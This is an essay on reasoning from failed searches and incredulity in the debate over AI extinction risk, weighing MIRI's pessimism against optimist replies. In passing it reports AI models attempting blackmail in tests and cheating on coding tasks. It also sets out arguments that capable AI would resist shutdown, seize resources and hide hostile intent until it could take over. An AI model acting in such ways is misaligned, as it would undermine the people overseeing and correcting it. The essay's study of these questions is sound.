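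Readers of the essay answered that an argument can be sound before anyone has tested its conclusion, and that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. For example, testing an AI too weak to deceive its trainers will not show whether a stronger one would. This seems right, but we still need evidence. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, and we believe her because her theory has held for other bridges.

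*The Problem* predicts that AI systems will pursue goals more persistently as they get better at long tasks, and that they will become better at deception as their general abilities grow. Researchers can test both predictions without waiting for a superintelligence, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for the theory as a whole. Neither the final step, in which everyone dies, nor the claim that everyone would survive can be tested safely.

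Pessimists must also count evidence in both directions. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of models attempting blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. If this behaviour makes their theory more probable, good behaviour must make it less probable, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply that the effect is small, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever goals the chatbots have.

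### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

Some optimists agree that nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do, and find this reassuring. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that the situation is completely uncertain and "therefore, it'll be fine". He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press and that we should go ahead with AI as we did with them.

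Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, would not justify concluding that the chance of their killing us was only 1%, because anyone could lower the figure further by inventing additional harmless motives.

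Past cases don't settle the matter either, because the estimated risk depends on which ones we choose. No major invention has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk close to zero. But Alexander points out that someone could instead count the times a more intelligent species replaced its ancestors and get a figure close to 100%.

Alexander's argument shows that we can't infer safety from uncertainty, but it doesn't support inferring disaster either. He also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule fails when several outcomes exclude one another. Giving 50% each to the aliens killing us, trading with us and ignoring us would add up to 150%. Alexander said he reached his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 33%, by thinking about the question at length, so he wasn't relying on the rule.

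Cowen had also argued that destruction is easy to describe ("boom!"), whereas a good future has many parts, and the longer people think about it, the harder it is for them to see how those parts fit together. If he is right, pessimists may expect disaster partly because it makes a simpler story.

### The missing solution

Pessimists sometimes report this difficulty. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one defender of the article made Marcus's complaint from the opposite side. The defender wrote that stories in which people use a few years of near-human AI to make superintelligence safer "look totally wild to me" and that it was "extremely difficult to see the mechanisms" behind them.

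The problem that these stories would have to solve is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In its barest form, the pessimists' argument is that no one can see how to align a superintelligence, so we will probably die. That is incomplete. Not having a parachute is alarming only if you have some reason to think you will be leaving the plane. MIRI gives several reasons for expecting an unaligned superintelligence to be deadly:

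- An AI that can complete long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its objective when something gets in the way, and being shut down would get in the way of almost any objective.
- Developers shape how an AI behaves without being able to choose its goals directly. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we ended up with a taste for junk food.
- Most goals would give a superintelligence a reason to take resources that people need, or to get rid of people as possible rivals.
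- Tests can't show how an AI would act if it really could take over. You wouldn't learn whether a politician would abuse power by watching him play a board game.

People can dispute each of these steps, but none of them depends on anyone's failure to imagine something. The lack of a known solution enters the argument later. MIRI says that it has studied the problem for two decades, that the field is nowhere near solving it, and that it sees no viable quick fix. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. To reach a figure that high, they need to assume that nobody will find a solution in time, which is a forecast about research. They defend the forecast on the grounds that the work might take generations, and they doubt that a crash programme could find enough experts able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Still, their inability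 to see a solution raises the estimate most at this step, and the forecast needs more support than the other steps give it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), agrees that there is no solution. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His figure isn't directly comparable with MIRI's, since it is only a lower bound and covers a fixed period, but he evidently doesn't think the lack of a plan makes death nearly certain. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted as evhub, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained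 very worried about later ones, so he isn't extrapolating from badly behaved models.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of chatbots on human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board, is also unsure that anyone has a solution. According to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. In practice they would probably fail for related reasons, so the true figure would be lower. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, which requires people to be able to trust those systems before the problem is solved.

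Others who see no solution ask for one. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked for a plan that would avoid putting AIs in charge and be less likely to end badly than doing so. The only one he knew of was not to build superintelligence, and he said it would be really good for someone to come up with a better plan. Similarly, in June 2023, Ng couldn't see how extinction would happen, so he asked.

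### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that safety may not require a single solution. Barnett and colleagues point out that LLMs became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered the key to alignment. OpenAI released models, noticed problems and fixed them in later versions, much as manufacturers did with cars and planes. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue, because AI will pass through many stages between being harmless and being able to take over the world. They suggest that Microsoft is at such a stage now, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world either.

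They also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution could influence our brains only through our genes, which don't record what we learn during our lives, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and the AI that results.

Some people claim to see how the problem might be solved. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, set out what he called a high-level picture of a technical solution. So "no one can see how" is not literally true, though an outline is still far from a working method, as RAND's list of requirements is from an actual extinction.

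Pessimists answer that gradual progress still ends in a first critical try. At some point an AI will be able to take over, and everything people have learned from weaker systems will have to hold for that one. In the LessWrong discussion, a pessimist supposed that two dozen things change between an AI too weak to take over and one that can. Developers might get early warning of twelve and imagine another six in advance, which would leave six that nobody had prepared for.

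A critic in the same discussion agreed that some risk is unavoidable, but denied that this makes failure likely. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the many differences between the two places. Counting the six surprises doesn't show whether any of them would make an AI that had behaved well turn against people, which is the question that matters. The critic accepted that one kind of change would be especially dangerous. If an AI were already working against its developers and waiting for its chance, they could learn very little from its good behaviour in earlier tests.

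## When disbelief counts as evidence

The philosopher David Lewis met more disbelief than most people, and he thought it counted for something. Lewis held that every way a world could be is a way that some world really is. On his view, there are worlds with talking donkeys as real as our own donkeys, though we can never reach them. Other philosophers often answered him with what he called an incredulous stare. Kieran Healy, who knew Lewis at Princeton, recalls in *David Lewis* (2002) that Lewis used to say, "I do not know how to refute an incredulous stare."

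Lewis defended the theory in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) mainly by its usefulness. With enough worlds, for instance, "there could be blue swans" means that some world has blue swans. He granted that the theory clashed badly with common sense. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, explains that Lewis considered this a serious drawback, but a reason to reject the theory only if some rival gave most of the same benefits without serious drawbacks of its own. Lewis spent a long chapter arguing that none did.

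Disbelief can count against a theory because people judge it by what they already believe. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, quotes an earlier remark by Lewis that people come to philosophy "already endowed with a stock of opinions". A theory that conflicts with many of those opinions needs stronger support. Someone who stares in disbelief is reporting a low prior in the formula for failed searches. That prior may be reasonable, but her disbelief gives her no reason to lower it further.

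By the early 1980s, Lewis's critics had backed up their incredulous stares with arguments. Robert Adams, for example, asked why doing evil would be wrong if the total good and evil across all worlds is the same whatever anyone does. Because Adams had stated an argument, Lewis could answer it, and he replied that a person who does evil still causes it. Robin Hanson, in *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, complains that other philosophers who reject the theory seem reduced to saying "just because, that's why". This is less embarrassing than it sounds, since people often have good grounds for a low prior even when they can't list them. But they can't expect that prior to persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

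### The argument that AI risk is ridiculous

Many people who dismiss extinction from AI offer little more than a stare. A writer on LessWrong, who was worried about AI, tried to work out what good reasons might lie behind it. The post imagines a sceptic called Bob, who hears about the danger from a believer called Alice. Bob has five arguments:

- **The trend.** Bob starts by assuming that most possible futures contain no people. But for about 12,000 years the total value of what people consume has kept rising, through every plague and war. He takes this as strong evidence that the future will be full of things people like.
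- **The record of clever theories.** Alice has a good theory of why AI is dangerous, but good theories often turn out to be wrong. If hers does, Bob goes back to the trend.
- **Science fiction.** A bad idea that makes a good story will reach Bob, while a bad idea that makes a dull one won't. Among the ideas he has heard, those from science fiction are therefore more likely to be bad.
- **Motive.** Alice may gain donations or social standing if Bob believes her, so he discounts what she tells him.
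- **Gloom online.** Most discussion of the risk happens on the internet, where people dwell on bad news.

All five are better than bare incredulity because people can check them. Bob's case depends mostly on the trend, since without it he has no reason to expect a good future even if Alice is wrong. But the curve that fits the data accelerates to infinity in 2047 and predicts nothing beyond that year, as the writer conceded in a footnote. If Bob trusts the curve, he should expect something unprecedented within about twenty years. A commenter added that the graph measures goods rather than people, so a world of machines making things for other machines could also continue the trend.

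The point about clever theories is stronger. The writer's example was the Marxist case for the collapse of capitalism, which probably looked convincing at the time, although another commenter said it had always sounded vague. The writer applied the same discount to Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory about AI, which, taken at face value, seemed to imply a 99% chance of catastrophe. This lowered the estimate to about 60%, made up of a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right and a 40% chance that he is wrong but catastrophe comes some other way. The risk can therefore still be high after a large allowance for unknown errors.

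Other readers replied that these rules of thumb are reasonable for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but that the detailed arguments should mostly replace them once someone has examined those arguments. If a mechanic who earns commission says your brake pads are worn out, his commission is a good reason for doubt until you measure the pads yourself, and hardly matters afterwards. Bob's points about motive and science fiction are like the commission. But the trend is evidence about the world, so it belongs among the detailed arguments. The record of clever theories also remains some reason for doubt after a careful reading, because careful readers accepted many of the theories that failed. Someone who has no time to read the arguments, or can't follow them, has little else to go on and isn't foolish to use the rules of thumb.

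### What gives a failed search weight

Bob's arguments don't involve looking for a way that AI could kill everyone. A sceptic who has looked and found none has another kind of evidence. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén applies the same formula, without false alarms, to pink elephants. Never having seen one is some evidence that there are none, but an official scout's failure to find any after years of looking would be much better evidence.

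The detection rate, d, depends partly on how many people looked, for how long, and how well they knew the subject. It also depends on how many workable plans there would be to find. Suppose there are a thousand conceivable plans and the searchers test fifty of them at random. If exactly one plan works, they have a 5% chance of testing it. If a hundred work, they have over a 99% chance of testing at least one. A failed search can therefore be strong evidence that something isn't easy while leaving open that somebody could do it in one obscure way.

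When the opponent is smarter than the people searching, a failed search is weaker evidence that no plan exists. Extinction risk depends on whether an AI could find a path, and people would almost never find a plan that only a superintelligence would think of, just as the novice would almost never guess Stockfish's moves. A developer who has looked for ways an AI could get around its safeguards and found none has the same problem. But even a superintelligence can't find a path that doesn't exist, and people can sometimes rule out a whole class of plans without guessing the opponent's moves, by working out what those plans would physically require, as the RAND researchers tried to do.

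People can also easily count the same doubt twice. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner started from the 13% chance of catastrophe on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. He ignored the arguments he thought bad and counted the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. He wrote that this would bring him to 30%, but doubling the odds of 13% gives 23%. He knew that even one bit was generous, because the people betting had surely heard that powerful AI might be dangerous. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by adopting the 13% and then lowering it because she can't see how AI would kill everyone. Many of the people who bet presumably couldn't see it either, so the 13% already reflects that difficulty.

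### Whose intuitions to trust

An expert who says "that would never work" may have searched through the possibilities in a second, without being able to say what she ruled out. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such judgments deserve trust. They came from opposing camps. Klein had studied fire commanders who chose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could tell who would do well, and kept feeling it even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

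In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both. Some could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Experts making long-term political forecasts don't meet these conditions, and Philip Tetlock found that their forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. A person's confidence in her judgment is a poor guide to whether it meets the conditions.

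Some questions about AI pass this test. An engineer who trains models every week has had practice predicting which runs will fail and has seen the results. A programmer who works with a coding model every day soon learns which tasks it gets wrong, though some of that knowledge goes out of date with the next model. It is harder to judge what AI will be able to do in five years, because the feedback comes slowly, and both experts and superforecasters guessed too low in the 2022 tournament. There is no feedback at all on whether AI will kill everyone. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage, where years of experience with other fires may not help. Everyone who has a gut feeling about superintelligence is in that position, including people who fear it.

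Professionals are often skilled at one part of their work and unskilled at another, and neither they nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Geoffrey Hinton probably went beyond his expertise when he made his forecast about radiologists.

Kahneman and Klein give warfare, along with poker, as an example of an uncertain environment that is still regular enough for people to develop skill. This seems to strengthen Gary Marcus's complaint that the pessimists know nothing about war. If experienced officers think a plan for conquering the world wouldn't work, their doubt is evidence against it, though weaker evidence if the plan belongs to an enemy unlike any they have fought.

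Trained intuition might still help if the dispute were mostly about present AI systems. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed on the state of the technology but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure, and nobody has had much practice at judging such questions.

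Speakers in the podcasts also left about a third of their causal premises unstated. Someone who can't see how AI would kill everyone may be missing a step the other side never stated.

### Failing to find a rival theory

Scientists sometimes treat their failure to think of an alternative to a theory as evidence for it. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, partly because nobody could find another explanation that fitted the data. They detected the Higgs particle in 2012. Their reasoning was close to the second form of the argument from personal incredulity, "I cannot imagine how this could be false, so it is true", but they had actually searched for alternatives and their conclusion was more modest.

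Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that such reasoning can be sound. By a correct theory they mean one that agrees with all observations, past and future, whether or not it is true in some deeper sense. The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists have a theory that fits the data. They search hard for another that fits as well, and find none.
2. Nobody knows how many such rivals exist. An empty search is more likely if there are few, so the failure makes it more probable that there are few.
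3. Scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the correct theory from several that fit. The fewer rivals there are, the better the chance that the theory they have is the correct one.
4. The failed search therefore makes the theory more probable.

Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or four, and that one of the theories that fit the evidence must be correct. If it has no rivals, it is certainly correct. If it has four, its chance is one in five. So before anyone searches for rivals, its probability is 60%. If scientists would find at least one of the four rivals half the time when they exist, an empty search raises the probability to about 73%. If they would find one 90% of the time, an empty search raises it to about 93%.

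The proof requires that the failed search for rivals changes our confidence in the theory only by changing our estimate of how many rivals exist, and that we aren't already certain there are infinitely many. Dawid and colleagues also assumed that the difficulty of the problem is unrelated to the number of rivals, but Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proved a more general version without this assumption.

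A bigger worry, which Dawid and colleagues raise, is that failing to find a rival theory also makes it more probable that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The failure may even support that explanation more than it supports the theory. They suggest judging by how similar theories have fared. If a field's theories have repeatedly made successful predictions, they probably had few rivals that fitted the evidence equally well, and the same may be true of its next theory.

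The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew the opposite lesson from the history of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have regularly failed to conceive of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported just as well, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. He examined three nineteenth-century theories of inheritance, by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Weismann, for example, thought that cells in a growing body become different because each kind receives a different share of the hereditary material. He didn't consider that every cell might keep the full set and switch different parts on and off, which is roughly what biologists now believe.

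Three theories from one field make a small sample. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) discusses another objection, that science as a whole may think of an alternative that individual scientists miss. He finds two replies to this objection inadequate. Dellsén accepts that Stanford is right about some theories, but argues that the danger of missing an alternative depends on how long scientists have accepted a theory and how their community works, so past failures don't count equally against every current theory.

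These arguments are about the detection rate, meaning the chance that people would have thought of an alternative if one existed. Stanford's cases suggest that it is low when a few people are working on a new subject, and his critics can reasonably reply that it rises as more people look for longer. Theories about superintelligence are recent, and no one has been able to test them on an actual superintelligence. The lack of another account of how this ends is therefore weak support for any of these theories, whether they predict a good ending or a bad one.

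### One calculation for both sides

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a path exists by which AI could cause human extinction. A team looks for one and finds nothing. Assume again that there are no false alarms.

Of a thousand such questions, 100 would have a path. A team with a detection rate of 20% would find 20 of those paths. It would find nothing on the other 980 questions, but 80 of those, or about 8%, would have a path. A team with a detection rate of 90% would find nothing on 910 questions, and only 10 of those, or about 1%, would have a path. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the detection rate for this question.

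Two people who start at 10% and read the same report can therefore end up at 8% and 1%. They disagree about the team's detection rate, though they might accuse each other of having too little imagination or too much.

The same calculation applies to a search for a method of aligning superintelligence. The table includes one person who starts with a probability of 10% and a more hopeful person who starts with 80%.

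| Question | Prior | After a failed search with d = 20% | After a failed search with d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a path to extinction? | 10% | about 8% | about 1% |
| Is there a workable alignment method? | 10% | about 8% | about 1% |
| Is there a workable alignment method? | 80% | about 76% | about 29% |

A pessimist may want to use the 20% column for extinction, because people are bad at imagining what a superintelligence would do, and the 90% column for alignment, because able researchers have worked on it for two decades. An optimist may want to do the reverse. Either could be right, since different people carried out the two searches, but each needs to explain why one search was so much better than the other.

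Failure to find an alignment method and failure to find a path to extinction differ as evidence in at least one way. An alignment method is useful only if people, perhaps with help from AI, find it before they need it, so their failure so far is direct evidence about how good they are at finding one. A path to extinction only has to be findable by the AI, and people's failure to find one is evidence about whether the AI could only to the extent that its abilities resemble theirs. This difference favours the pessimists, though less so if AI systems become good at alignment research before they become dangerous.

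### Extraordinary claims

Marc Andreessen has applied to AI risk the maxim, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim is arithmetically sound. The strength of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Raising a claim from one chance in a thousand to an even chance takes a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, while raising it from Zoellner's 13% takes only about seven. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on how improbable the claim was to begin with.

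People disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Andreessen thinks it is the claim that software will kill everybody, while a pessimist thinks it is the claim that people will build something much smarter than themselves and stay in charge of it. Neither has ever happened, so each side can call the other's claim extraordinary. If one side gets that label accepted, it has won much of the argument before anyone produces evidence.

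Zoellner would let expert surveys or prediction markets decide. That is better than letting each side decide for itself, but his critics objected that Manifold's bettors aren't necessarily experts and that a single average hides a very wide spread of opinion. Zoellner also asks anyone who departs from the consensus for a one- or two-sentence argument in which every claim is self-evident or backed by evidence. He is right that long chains of reasoning are fragile, since five independent steps that are each 80% likely have about a 33% chance of all being true. But an argument can also be long because the listener is new to the subject, or because it describes several separate routes to the same result, and extra routes make the result more likely.

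Settling who has the burden of proof in a debate doesn't settle what to do. A tenant who smells gas hasn't proved there is a leak, and her landlord may be right to doubt it, but she should still open a window. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm, multiplied by how much of it the precaution would prevent, outweighs the precaution's downsides. Zoellner thinks every argument for catastrophe he knows of is bad or weak, but he still puts the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20%. One of his readers said this would make AI risk the most important thing in the world.

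Opening a window takes little effort, however, while halting AI development would make people lose or wait for medical advances and other benefits. If the stakes alone could justify any precaution, anyone who imagined a terrible enough disaster could demand anything, so claims about the disaster's probability still need evidence. People who want a halt also claim that it would reduce the danger enough to be worth those losses, and it is fair to ask them for evidence of that too.
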